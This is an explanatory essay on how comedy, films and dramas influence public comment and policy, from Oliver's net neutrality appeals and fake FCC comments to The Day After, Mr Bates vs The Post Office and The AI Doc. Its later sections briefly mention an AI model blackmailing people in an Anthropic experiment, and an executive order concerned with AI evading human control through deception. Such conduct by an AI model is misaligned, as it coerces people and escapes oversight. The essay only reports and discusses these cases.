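John Oliver often ends a segment by telling viewers what they can do about the problem. Bode and Becker (2018), in *Go Fix It*, tested these appeals in an experiment on net neutrality. The comedy made people more likely to take small steps on the issue, but no more likely to attempt harder political acts. It also did not raise their political efficacy, the sense that they can take part in politics.

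Commenting on a docket fits that pattern well. Typing a few lines into a web form takes minutes, while going to a hearing or joining an advocacy group takes at least an evening. So a comedian can probably draw a large number of comments without getting many people to stay active until the agency's next chairman reopens the question.

The efficacy result seems to conflict with a popular theory. *Political comedy as a gateway to news use, internal efficacy, and participation* proposes that comedy leads viewers to follow the news, which makes them feel more competent and so take part more in politics. An experiment that tests one segment could easily miss a process that takes months.

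Surveys of regular viewers give more favourable results. *Maybe it Is More Than a Joke* (Baumgartner and Lockerbie, 2018) used the 2012 American National Election Studies, a large national survey, and found that people who watched *The Daily Show* or *The Colbert Report* took part in politics more than people who did not. Watching David Letterman's gentler programme showed no such link. In 2006, Baumgartner and another researcher had suggested that Jon Stewart might be keeping young people from voting, so this finding is something of a reversal. But it is a correlation, and politically active people may prefer political jokes.

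### What Oliver's 2014 segment added

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) published its net neutrality proposal on 15 May 2014, and Oliver's segment aired on Sunday 1 June. NPR reported just after the broadcast that the FCC had received more than 45,000 comments through its official system since 15 May. Writers often credit Oliver with these 45,000 comments, but the total includes two weeks of comments submitted before the segment aired. Another 300,000 emails had reached an inbox that the FCC opened in late April, and that total also includes emails sent before the broadcast. A more useful comparison, also from NPR, is that the next most popular FCC measure had drawn just under 2,000 formal comments.

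In *What drove spike in public comments on net neutrality?*, the Pew Research Center counted 3,076 comments to the FCC in the week before the segment and 79,838 in the week after, about 26 times as many. The increase of roughly 77,000 equals about 17% of the nearly 450,000 comment records that the FCC released for the first comment period.

That is a crude estimate of Oliver's contribution. Campaigners were also active that week, which would make it too high. But the clip had more than 5 million YouTube views by the time Pew published its analysis, and some viewers must have submitted comments later in June or in July, which would make it too low.

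Pew also checked whether ordinary news coverage could explain the jump. Coverage in 23 large newspapers peaked in mid-May, when the FCC announced its proposal, and did not rise much in June. The three main cable news channels mentioned net neutrality 28 times between early February and mid-July (16 on MSNBC, nine on Fox News and three on CNN), but never in late May or early June. Google searches, however, peaked in early June. With so little news coverage then, Oliver's segment is by far the best explanation for that week's jump.

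John Oliver's segment is a poor explanation for the second surge in comments, which came in mid-July, just before the first deadline. *The Role of the Networked Public Sphere* (Faris, Roberts and colleagues, 2016) found that this surge was several times larger than the one in June. News coverage did not rise in July either. Pew found the same 82-character passage, taken from the templates of two campaign sites, Battle for the Net and Dear FCC, in 45% of the comments submitted in the final week.

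The two causes are hard to separate completely, because Battle for the Net put Oliver's whole segment on its home page and wrote in the caption that nobody explained the issue better. Someone who watched the clip there and then used the site's form would be counted in the data as recruited by the campaign. Oliver's segment also received more links from other sites than any other item in the 2014 debate, ahead of President Obama's statement in November.

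### Who wrote the first 800,000 comments

*Narrowing the Gap* (Freelon, Becker and colleagues, 2016) examined all the comments from the first round. Advocacy groups had often submitted many comments in one file, and separating them gave 801,781 comments. Removing repeat submissions from the same name and postcode left 718,592 commenters. The researchers used software to group comments with similar text, then traced the largest groups to the organisations that had supplied the wording.

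| Source of the text | Position on net neutrality | Commenters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREDO Action, the activist arm of a mobile phone company | For | 114,926 | 16% |
| Battle for the Net, a coalition of four advocacy groups | For | 98,728 | 14% |
| Daily Kos, a progressive blog | For | 95,713 | 13% |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | For | 79,409 | 11% |
| American Commitment, a conservative group | Against | 11,610 | 2% |
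| Six smaller campaigns | Five for, one against | 21,323 | 3% |
| No campaign identified | Not classified | 296,883 | 41% |

Oliver gave his viewers no text to copy, so most of their comments would fall in the last row, along with comments from other people who wrote in their own words and from campaigns the software missed. That row is therefore closer to an upper limit on the number of comments he directly prompted than an estimate of it, though it leaves out comments from viewers who used a campaign's form.

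The mix of commenters also changed. Among comments whose writers' sex the researchers could guess from a first name, women wrote 18.8% in the week before the segment and 36.6% in the week ending 20 June. Freelon and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because surveys showed that political comedy had a mostly male audience. Oliver may have brought in the new commenters, or progressive campaigns may have, since their commenters were about twice as likely to be women as other commenters were.

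Other evidence suggests Oliver mostly activated people who already knew about the issue. In a YouGov poll taken less than a month before the broadcast, those who recognised the term "net neutrality" were disproportionately male and college-educated, much like the usual audience for political comedy. Freelon and colleagues think this overlap may explain why so many viewers responded. They add that some would see the episode as an exception, since Oliver's other calls to action have not produced anything comparable. The 2014 surge is therefore probably a poor guide to what similar campaigns would achieve.

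### From the May proposal to the February rule

The FCC's May 2014 proposal left room for internet providers to charge for faster delivery if the terms were "commercially reasonable". The rule it adopted in February 2015 instead reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service under Title II of the Communications Act, the part of the law that covers telephone companies, which gave the agency much firmer authority over providers. The comments came between the two versions, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the change.

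On 10 September, during the second round of comments, websites joined a protest called the Internet Slowdown, displaying a spinning loading symbol and urging visitors to contact officials. The organisers counted more than 40,000 participating sites, over 300,000 phone calls and close to 800,000 additional comments to the FCC. But an analysis by the Sunlight Foundation, an open-government group, found that 60% of second-round comments opposed net neutrality. American Commitment's form letters alone made up 56.5% of that round's total.

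Opponents sent more comments than supporters in that round, though agencies don't count comments as votes. But the opponents' campaign worked mainly by email, and almost nobody outside it noticed. News reports focused on the huge total and on the supporters' side. So did Obama and the FCC's chairman, Tom Wheeler, who wrote on Twitter that more than 4 million comments had "helped shape" the proposal. Faris and colleagues conclude that the opponents' effort backfired because it added to a total that people took as support for the rules.

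Some of the people who signed those form letters may not have known what they were opposing. American Commitment's first-round letter never used the phrase "net neutrality" and complained of "crippling new regulations" that the FCC had not yet settled on. Supporters of net neutrality made mistakes too. The form letter from *The Nation*, a progressive magazine, said internet providers would pay for fast lanes, when websites would have paid for them.

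On 10 November Obama called for strong rules and for reclassification. More than 2,000 stories about net neutrality appeared that week, more than in any other week that year. Insiders gave different explanations for his decision. The *Wall Street Journal* credited young White House staff who understood the internet and the heads of start-ups such as Etsy, Tumblr and Kickstarter, whose lobbying the lawyer Marvin Ammori had organised. *National Journal* partly credited the online campaign. Both publications treated Obama's speech as the turning point and noted that his party had just lost the midterm elections and that he was then looking for things he could achieve without Congress.

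Faris and colleagues make the strongest case for the public's influence. They note that an earlier chairman proposed a version of reclassification in 2010 and retreated after both parties in Congress objected. They argue that public mobilisation was the only significant new factor between May and November 2014. The midterm defeat also fell within those months, so this claim is too strong. In January, a federal court had struck down the FCC's previous rules, which made a firmer legal basis more attractive to any chairman who wanted rules.

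More plausibly, the comments made a choice safer for a president who already leaned towards it. Presidents seldom intervene openly in an agency's decision, and Obama cited public support when he explained why he was doing so. Officials who want to act can use a large number of comments to justify it, whether or not the comments changed their minds.

Some legal scholars see this as a benefit of moving comments online. Moxley argues in the *Administrative Law Review* that agencies can use online comments to learn about political pressure and to draw on knowledge scattered among the public. The 2014 docket is better evidence for the first benefit, because most of the big campaigns gave supporters finished letters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, however, asked its supporters to say why net neutrality mattered to them, and many added personal testimony.

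### The second appeal and the fabricated comments

In the spring of 2017 Ajit Pai, whom President Trump had made chairman of the FCC, proposed to undo the 2015 rules. Oliver returned to the subject on 7 May. He asked gamers, YouTube celebrities and Instagram models to unite "like you successfully did three years ago", the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported. He told viewers they couldn't claim to be too busy when 540,000 people had commented on Beyoncé's pregnancy announcement. His staff had set up a web address, a rude pun on the agency's initials, that led directly to the page for comments.

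Within days the docket held more than 520,000 comments. The FCC's site slowed badly, and the agency blamed a cyberattack. In August 2018 its inspector general reported that there had been no attack and that the traffic came from people responding to the programme.

Oliver's viewers cannot have written all 520,000 comments, however. The technology site ZDNet found that tens of thousands of comments arriving that week repeated one paragraph attacking the 2015 rules, and people named on some of them said they had not submitted them.

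This was a small sample of what followed. The docket eventually held more than 22 million comments, and in May 2021 the New York Attorney General published the results of a long investigation, which found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. The fakes came from both sides:

- **Against the rules.** Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments. They paid millions of dollars to firms that recruit people online, often by offering prizes or discounts, and these firms were supposed to obtain each person's agreement. Nearly all of them simply invented the agreement and attached real people's names and addresses to the comments. The Attorney General did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though their campaign had ignored warning signs.
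- **For the rules.** Investigators traced more than 9.3 million fake comments using invented identities. One 19-year-old college student had submitted 7.7 million of them with automated software.

Three of the recruiting firms agreed to pay a total of more than $4 million in penalties. The student's fake comments supported Oliver's side, so a newspaper reader who saw "22 million comments" in 2017 could not tell how many came from viewers, paid firms or the student.

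The Benton Institute's earlier commentary, *Dominated by the Digital Elite*, appeared when the docket held about 15 million comments. It argued that even the genuine ones under-represented poor, minority and older Americans, because people who campaign online tend to be better off.

On 14 December 2017 the FCC voted 3–2 along party lines to repeal the rules. In its order, the majority said it had relied on comments about the substance of the law and policy, and that the number of comments did not matter.

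The two episodes come close to a controlled test of whether comments influence an agency, because the same comedian made the same appeal on the same issue to the same agency under different leadership. The agency moved towards what the commenters wanted in 2014 and away from it in 2017, although the second surge was larger even after discounting the fake comments. Party control explains the outcomes far better than the volume of comments does. Two cases cannot rule out a weaker effect of comments, though, and the chairman in 2014 had left the question open, while Pai had opposed the rules since before they were adopted.

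### Why a million form letters count for little

A leading statement of an agency's duty to answer significant comments comes from *Home Box Office v. FCC*, a 1977 case brought by Oliver's network. The court wrote that the chance to comment is "meaningless unless the agency responds to significant points" that the public raises, but an agency can answer a million identical letters with a single paragraph in the final rule.

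Agency staff therefore sort comments before reading them. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies consider using software to find identical and near-identical comments, and said they might publish one example instead of the whole set. Publishing one example doesn't change the comments' legal effect, because the point is still in the record, though campaign organisers sometimes complain that the practice silences people.

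Research suggests that agencies learn little from mass comment campaigns. In 2009, the political scientist Stuart Shulman reported on emails about mercury pollution that supporters of the campaign group MoveOn had sent to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). He studied the thousand longest emails that supporters had added to or edited, and found that only a tiny portion contained new information that might have been relevant to the agency. Steven Balla and colleagues later examined more than a thousand mass comment campaigns directed at the EPA and found that the agency was less responsive to them than to technical comments.

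These studies concern one agency and mostly environmental rules, where much depends on engineering and cost figures that ordinary people do not have. Net neutrality turned more on values and on how people used the internet. A customer's account of a provider slowing down a video service would have been useful evidence. Oliver could have asked viewers for such accounts, but he asked for anger, which was funnier and drew more comments.

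What happened to the rule next depended on courts and elections. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the 2015 rules in 2016 and most of their repeal in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), deferring to the agency's reading of the law both times. In the 2019 case, however, it sent some issues back to the FCC and refused to let the agency forbid states from passing their own rules. Under President Biden, a Democratic majority at the FCC restored net neutrality in April 2024.

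That June, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. On 2 January 2025 a federal appeals court in Cincinnati applied the decision and struck down the restored rules, holding that broadband is an "information service" and the FCC therefore had no power to impose them. Later that year, advocacy groups decided not to take the case to the Supreme Court. California and some other states still have their own net neutrality laws.

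The rule that followed Oliver's first segment lasted from June 2015 to June 2018. The final ruling depended on the meaning of words in a 1996 statute, so ten times as many comments would not have changed the outcome. *Loper Bright* also makes future comment surges on similar questions less effective, because agencies now have less room to reinterpret their own powers in response to public pressure.

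### ABC asks its audience to write

The most recent large surge came from ABC's defence of *The View*, a daytime talk show that mixes entertainment with political interviews and often criticises President Trump. Federal law requires a station that gives airtime to one candidate for office to offer rivals equal opportunities, but exempts genuine news interviews. In 2002 the FCC decided that the show qualified for the exemption. In March 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau told ABC's Houston station to ask for a new ruling, and ABC filed a petition on 7 May.

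The FCC's notice (2026) invited comments until 22 June and replies until 6 July. In a second proceeding with its own docket, the FCC had ordered eight ABC-owned stations to apply early to renew licences not due for review until 2028, according to NewscastStudio's *ABC encourages viewers to weigh in FCC proceedings against ‘The View’* (2026).

On 22 June, the last day for first-round comments, ABC ran an advertisement during *The View* with a QR code linking to the FCC's site. The agency called the campaign "misleading" (Bloomberg Law, *ABC Launches Ad Campaign Challenging FCC Amid License Review*, 2026). By the next day, the docket held nearly 28,000 comments (Winslow, *FCC Flooded with Nearly 28K Comments on 'The View'*, 2026).

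In early July ABC put the total at more than 77,000 comments and said that "an undeniable majority" supported the programme (Noveck, 2026, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*). About 49,000 of them, nearly two thirds, had therefore arrived after the network's appeal. The timing is consistent with the broadcast having prompted these comments, but others had also been calling for people to write in. In a post on 17 June, Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, had urged readers to comment (Masnick and Bode, *equal time rule*).

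The claim about the majority comes from ABC, an interested party, and after 2017 any such count needs checking for form letters and false names. The claim is still plausible, because the advertisement reached only people who watch *The View*, and they tend to like the show.

Masnick predicted that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, would ignore the comments, but thought they mattered because they would put public opposition on the record. Carr answered ABC's campaign by saying, "We're going to follow the facts and the law wherever they take us" (Jacobson, 2026, *Carr’s FCC ABCs*). That accurately describes an agency's duty, but he could have said the same if he had already decided. In mid-July, *FCC Poised to Rule ABC’s “The View” Is Not a News Program*, a post by the staff of the conservative host Sean Hannity, relayed reports that the agency was preparing to rule against the show. At the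 end of the month, ABC was still attacking the FCC's investigations, this time in court (Venable, 2026, *ABC's Been Defending The View Against FCC Interference. The Latest Call Out*).

Comments could do less in this proceeding than in the net neutrality dockets because the FCC was deciding how an existing law applied to one programme, not writing a general rule. The legal question is whether the programme meets the test for a news interview. An expert on broadcasting law can help answer that more than 77,000 fans saying they value the interviews.

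The threat of a ruling from the agency was also enough to change what went on air. *The View* had been booking fewer candidates since February, according to Tani (2026), in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*. That was months before anyone could comment on the decision, and a surge of public support did not obviously reverse the change.

### The AI dockets

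Federal requests for comment on AI have drawn few responses compared with these numbers. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked what a national AI Action Plan should include, and it received just over 10,000 comments by the March deadline. They came from technology companies, trade associations, universities, advocacy groups and a great many individuals, who often complained that companies were training AI on copyrighted work without permission.

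The administration published the plan in July 2025. None of its more than 90 proposed federal actions dealt with copyright. Because the office had asked for ideas rather than proposed a rule, it did not have to explain why it had left out a subject that so many people had raised.

The US Copyright Office also received more than 10,000 comments, from every state and dozens of other countries, on an AI inquiry it had opened in August 2023. It asked about training data, whether anyone can own the copyright in AI-generated work, and digital replicas of people's voices and faces. The office responded with three reports. In the first, published in July 2024, it urged Congress to pass a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas. In the second, published in January 2025, it said that copyright protects only the human contribution to a work. In the third, released as a draft in May 2025, it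 concluded that some AI training on copyrighted material would be lawful and some would not. President Trump dismissed the head of the office the day after the draft came out.

The Copyright Office engaged with the comments much more closely than the White House did, and its reports discuss the commenters' arguments at length. But it could not turn those arguments into binding rules on AI training, because courts decide what counts as fair use and only Congress can change the statute.

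Neither total looks like the result of a broadcast, since Oliver's long segments on AI, in February 2023 and June 2025, both fell outside the two comment periods. Musicians, authors, actors and illustrators already had unions, guilds and trade groups to tell them about a docket, and many had a direct financial reason to write. This is closer to the first-round campaigns of 2014 than to Oliver's surge that June, and it probably explains why copyright dominated so much of the discussion. People who might one day lose a job to AI, or who fear that it will escape human control, have no comparable organisation to tell them when a docket is open.

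AI policy has also raised few questions that a viewer could answer with a yes or a no. In 2014, Oliver could reduce a single FCC proposal to whether cable companies should be allowed to sell fast lanes. The conditions that made this possible are mostly missing from AI policy. The FCC could at least claim authority over internet providers under an existing statute, while no federal agency has general authority over AI. The FCC had also published a draft that people could oppose. A request for ideas, such as the White House asking the public for its AI priorities, gives a comedian no proposal to attack.

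The sides are also less clear with AI. Amazon, Google, Facebook, Netflix and Microsoft publicly opposed the 2014 proposal, and Oliver joked about activists and corporations being on the same side. With AI, people want to regulate several of those companies. Their critics disagree about whether the remedy should be payment for artists, age limits, liability or a pause, so a single instruction to viewers would please only some of the critics.

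A few AI policy questions have been close to yes-or-no questions. In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission to make a rule against deceptive AI-generated content in campaign advertising. The commission invited comments and received a few thousand. In September 2024 it declined to begin a rulemaking, saying that the existing ban on fraudulently impersonating a candidate applied regardless of the technology used. A comedian could have explained the proposal in two minutes, using a fake video of a senator to show the danger, and the comment deadline would have given viewers a reason to act that week.

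## Films and dramas: when fiction and documentary reach officials

Films and television dramas usually don't ask viewers to do anything, so their influence is harder to trace than that of a comedian who asks viewers to file a comment by a set date. A film or drama might make the public more concerned about a subject, lead newspapers to cover it, or affect a president who happens to watch it, and any of these could happen without the others.

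### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and the survivors in nearby Lawrence, Kansas, die slowly of radiation sickness. About 100 million Americans watched it (Overpeck, 2012, *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*). Reagan administration officials had been telling the public that people could survive a nuclear war, and one of them, Thomas K. Jones, said everyone would make it if there were enough shovels to dig shelters.

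Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons got advance copies and organised viewing parties across the country. One boasted that ABC was "doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives feared she was right, and the publisher of *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria".

The film, or the publicity around it, seems to have raised attention to nuclear war. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was considerably more salient. People also thought they were less likely to survive one, had less desire to survive, and felt less able to help prevent it.

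Schofield and Pavelchak found that people were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities after *The Day After* aired, especially if they had watched it. Steyaert (1985) predicted the opposite, that the film would discourage people from acting because it frightened them without offering a remedy.

Many of the changes also appeared among people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak credit the huge publicity, but other events could have contributed. For example, Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast.

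*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) used random national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film, which left much less time for other events to interfere. Views on armaments and nuclear war did not change. The one surprising shift was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped President Reagan. The study also examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups, and found no new movement against nuclear weapons.

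The film may have had few people left to persuade. By 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze, though about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one, and scenes of dying farmers could not settle that doubt. Powell notes in a master's thesis that fear of an imminent nuclear war had peaked in 1982, so the film reached a public whose alarm was already fading.

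Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David almost six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he called the film "very effective" and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". But he concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent", which was already his policy. On the night of the broadcast, his secretary of state, George Shultz, went on ABC to argue that the film showed why American policy was right. Reagan went ahead with placing new missiles in Europe, and Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy.

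The historian Beth Fischer sees a larger effect from *The Day After*. Her 1997 book *The Reagan Reversal*, as summarised in American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, argues that Reagan had begun to soften his position by January 1984 because he feared that confrontation could end in nuclear war. She points to the film, the Soviet Union's shooting down of a Korean airliner, and a NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow.

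The main objection is that Reagan was already showing some flexibility. In February 1983 he spent two hours talking with the Soviet ambassador, against the wishes of his hard-line advisers. Even if Fischer is right about the timing, nobody can separate the film's effect from the effects of the airliner and the exercise. Popular accounts go further and link the film to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but that came four years later, when the Soviet Union had a new leader.

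### Thirty episodes of *Borgen*

Researchers studied *The Day After* because it was already a national event, which biases the evidence in the same way as studying famous satire segments does.

The study of the Danish political drama *Borgen* avoids much of this bias. Boukes and colleagues included all 30 episodes broadcast from 2010 to 2013, not just those people remembered. About 1.5 million people, or 27% of the population, watched each one. For each episode's main topic, the researchers looked for both a brief rise in attention and a lasting change. They analysed searches and newspaper coverage, controlling for each when analysing the other.

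| Measure | Attention rose | Attention fell | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches (28 episodes with data) | Gender equality, immigration, Greenland, healthcare reform | Extradition, Somali piracy, coalition government | 21 episodes |
| Newspaper stories (29 episodes with data) | European Commission, corruption | Economic policy | 26 episodes |

A drama is unlikely to make people less interested in piracy, so the negative results suggest that chance also produced some of the positive ones. The study had 114 usable tests, and the researchers found ten significant effects. Chance alone would produce about six at the usual threshold for significance.

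The most convincing result is for gender equality, where searches jumped when the episode aired and soon dropped back. The increase for immigration came about four weeks after the episode, during a burst of news coverage that is a likelier cause. Boukes and colleagues trust only the short-lived effects, which leaves one episode with an effect on searches and one with an effect on newspapers.

These figures may slightly understate how much a drama can lead viewers to look up an issue. People could have searched for words the researchers did not track, and a drama that takes up a new topic every week gives viewers less reason to pursue any of them. *Schindler's List*, which an earlier study linked to more news coverage of the Holocaust, stayed on one subject for three hours. But *Borgen* was a hit, so the study doesn't show what effect dramas have when few people watch them.

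The study also did not measure what politicians did, and one anecdote suggests that this omission matters. After an episode about prostitution, Mai Henriksen, a Conservative politician, proposed legalising it and giving prostitutes access to unemployment benefits. She may have held this opinion long before the episode, but she later said it was "smart to use Borgen as a lever" to start a debate. Neither searches nor newspaper stories about prostitution rose significantly.

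### *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*

The British case is the strongest evidence that a drama can affect a government. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The system showed money missing when none was. The Post Office blamed the people who ran the branches and prosecuted hundreds of them. Together with cases brought by other prosecutors, this led to more than 900 convictions. Some of those convicted went to prison, and several people caught up in the scandal killed themselves.

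Journalists, campaigners and lawyers had spent years exposing the problem before ITV made a drama about it. Rebecca Thomson broke the story in *Computer Weekly* in 2009, and postmasters formed a campaign group the same year. *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill* (Evennett, 2024), a House of Lords briefing, describes what followed. In 2013 investigators hired by the Post Office reported faults in the system. A group of 555 claimants sued, and in December 2019 the Post Office settled for £42.5 million plus costs, of which £31 million went to the company that financed the lawsuit. Days later the High Court ruled that Horizon had contained bugs and errors. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and a public inquiry gained full legal powers that June.

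Nick Wallis, a journalist who had followed the case for years, expected the April 2021 ruling to make the story huge. It did not, he recalls in Post Office Scandal's *Political leaders respond to Post Office drama as matter is debated*. By the end of 2023, courts had overturned only 93 of the convictions. The final steps then came quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 November 2023 | The government introduces a bill to fund compensation |
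| 14 December | An official advisory board asks the government to overturn all 900 or so convictions |
| 19 December | The postal minister, Kevin Hollinrake, tells MPs he has asked for legal advice on what more he can do |
| 1 January 2024 | ITV begins broadcasting *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* |
| 10 January | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces a law to clear the postmasters |
| 13 March | The government introduces the bill |
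| 24 May | The bill becomes law |

The drama moved the public and the press. A petition to strip the Post Office's former chief executive of an honour reached a million signatures, and more than 100 new victims contacted one law firm. Officials also acknowledged its influence. In the Commons on 8 January, the government's representative said that watching the programme had "only reinforced our zeal" for justice, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Horizon* (2024). Kevan Jones, an MP who had campaigned on the issue for years, told the unusually busy chamber, "I think we need more TV dramas". The Post Office's chief executive told the Lord Chancellor that the publicity had been a "spur" to finding ways to speed things up (Read (2024), in *Post Office Convictions & Compensation*).

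But ministers had received the proposed remedy before the first episode aired. In its letter of 14 December, *Post Office Convictions* (2023), the Horizon Compensation Advisory Board explained that the appeals process was failing because the Post Office had lost or destroyed evidence and many victims distrusted the authorities too much to appeal. The board argued that clearing the innocent justified acquitting a few guilty people. The government cited the board's recommendation in its letter to all MPs on 10 January, *Addressing the Post Office Horizon Scandal* (2024). The Post Office had also paid £124.7 million in compensation through two schemes by the end of 2023 (Post Office, *Horizon compensation figures at year-end 2023*, 2023), and the compensation bill that became law on 25 January was in Parliament before the broadcast (Westminster Brief, *Post Office (Horizon System) Compensation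 Act 2024*, 2024).

Clearing everyone by statute was much more controversial. Parliament had never quashed convictions this way, and Sir Robert Neill, who chaired the Commons Justice Committee, called it "most undesirable". Hollinrake agreed but thought it the "least-worst option". A general election was also due within about a year. The drama probably had its greatest effect here, by making it politically harder to refuse the board's proposal than to override the courts. Ministers accepted the proposal within nine days of ITV's first episode. They might have accepted it without the drama, but hardly that quickly.

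Despite the public outrage, the bill excluded people whose appeals the Court of Appeal had already rejected and those the Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted.

### Biden's film and the killer robots

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the Associated Press reported that he had recently watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is an AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening scenes. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the AP that if the president had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

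This is good evidence that Biden saw the film and that at least one aide thought it made an impression, but it doesn't show that the film caused the order. The White House had already announced in July, when seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments, that it was developing an executive order. The film had been in American cinemas for only nine days by then. The same report also described Biden's reactions to fake images of himself and to software that clones voices. Reed spoke to reporters on the day of the order's launch, when a story about Tom Cruise was useful publicity.

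Some of the order's wording resembles the plot. Its definition of the most powerful models included those that could help an AI evade human control through deception. But safety researchers had worried about this risk for years, and officials could have taken the idea from them. Comparing drafts from before and after Biden's film night would show whether the film changed the wording. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

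Years of science fiction may shape opinion more than any one film. *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), by the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, surveyed American attitudes to "killer robots", meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. People who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. But people choose their own films, so the films may not explain their views. Someone who distrusts the military may enjoy *The Terminator* for that reason, and would have opposed autonomous weapons without seeing it.

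Opposition in a survey is also weak evidence of salience, because a person can firmly oppose killer robots when asked and never think about them otherwise.

### *The AI Doc*

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is the most ambitious recent attempt to do for AI what *The Day After* tried to do for nuclear war. It premiered at the Sundance festival and opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Daniel Roher, one of its two directors, won an Academy Award for *Navalny*. He was expecting his first child and wanted to know whether it was safe to bring one into a world with advanced AI.

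Roher interviews researchers who fear extinction, then enthusiasts who expect AI to cure diseases, then critics such as the linguist Emily Bender, who talk about the people AI already affects. He finishes with the heads of the leading AI companies. When he asks Sam Altman of OpenAI to promise that everything will be fine, Altman replies, "That is impossible." According to TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity* (2026), the film ends up supporting international coordination, openness from companies, legal accountability and adaptive regulation.

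Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology and one of the interviewees, told the Associated Press that he hoped the film would be "kind of like 'An Inconvenient Truth'" for AI. The film closes with his call to action and a code that viewers can scan to reach a website.

The figures so far measure interest in *The AI Doc* but not its influence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported 5.8 million YouTube views for the trailer. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Theatres Show Apocalyptic-Yet-Optimistic New Movie, 'The AI Doc'* reported that 6,948 people had signed up for the film's newsletter by early April, when hundreds of cinemas were showing it. Signing up takes seconds, so even this is weak evidence of commitment.

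Nobody appears to have surveyed audiences before and after they saw it. A survey of ticket buyers would also mostly reach people who were already interested in AI. Nicholas Meyer, who directed *The Day After*, insisted on television to avoid such a self-selected audience. He said he wanted to reach "the guy who's waiting for *The Flying Nun* to come on".

In *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise*, Siskind and Gormely (2026) of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told congressional staff in May that they needed to see the film. Their recommendation is not evidence that any staff saw it or that a legislator changed a bill afterwards.

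Critics found different faults with the film. The *Los Angeles Times* thought it treated the audience like children, and the *New York Times* found it more confusing than clarifying. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects that Roher lets alarming claims pass unchecked. Her best example is Anthropic's blackmail experiment. In the film, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research says the model learned to blackmail on its own. Weiss-Blatt points out that the researchers went through hundreds of prompts and put the model under heavy pressure before it did so.

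She is less convincing when she rejects the claim that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. She rightly says that laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection already apply to AI companies. But a sandwich shop generally needs a permit before it opens, and nobody in the United States needed one to train a powerful model when the film came out.

She also thinks viewers should know more about the interviewees. Eliezer Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and Harris's organisation received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly to coordinate messages about existential risk. Viewers who knew this might still find their arguments persuasive, but would be less likely to see Harris as a neutral guide to the two camps.

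### Whether a remedy was ready and officials watched

| Case | Had anyone drafted a remedy? | Did officials watch? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* | Campaigners had a freeze proposal, which Reagan opposed | Yes, the president | No immediate change in policy |
| *Borgen* on prostitution | No government proposal | At least one politician used the episode | A proposal, but no measurable rise in attention |
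| *Mr Bates* | Yes, and ministers were already seeking legal advice | Yes, the government's speaker said so | A promise of legislation in nine days and a law in under five months |
| *Mission: Impossible* | Yes, the White House was preparing an order | Yes, the president | The order, which was coming anyway |
| *The AI Doc* | Broad aims, with no particular bill | Not established | No policy change traced to it |

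Officials watched the film or programme in at least three of these cases, but only the British programme seems to have changed what they did. The films disturbed both Reagan and Biden, but Reagan took the one he saw as support for his existing policy, and Biden's staff were already writing the order.

The nuclear freeze was a ready remedy that was simple, popular and well organised, but that was not enough either. The postmasters' case differed because the responsible minister already accepted that the government had to do more. He needed a reason to move quickly and to take a step that lawyers disliked. The victims were also identifiable, judges had already established the facts, and the Post Office supported the new law. These conditions fit John Kingdon's account, in which attention, a workable proposal and political motive have to coincide.

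These are famous cases, so the comparison has the same bias that the *Borgen* study was designed to avoid. Dozens of other dramas may have reached a sympathetic minister with a proposal in hand and still changed nothing.

With that caution, the British case is a better guide to some AI risks than to others. A family suing a chatbot company has a real story and court documents, and legislators may already have a liability bill awaiting a vote. A drama about that family, broadcast at the right time, could repeat much of what happened in January 2024. A film about human extinction is more like *The Day After*, because it depicts something that hasn't happened, with no victims to interview and no agreed bill to pass.

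## Which AI risks are covered, feared and legislated

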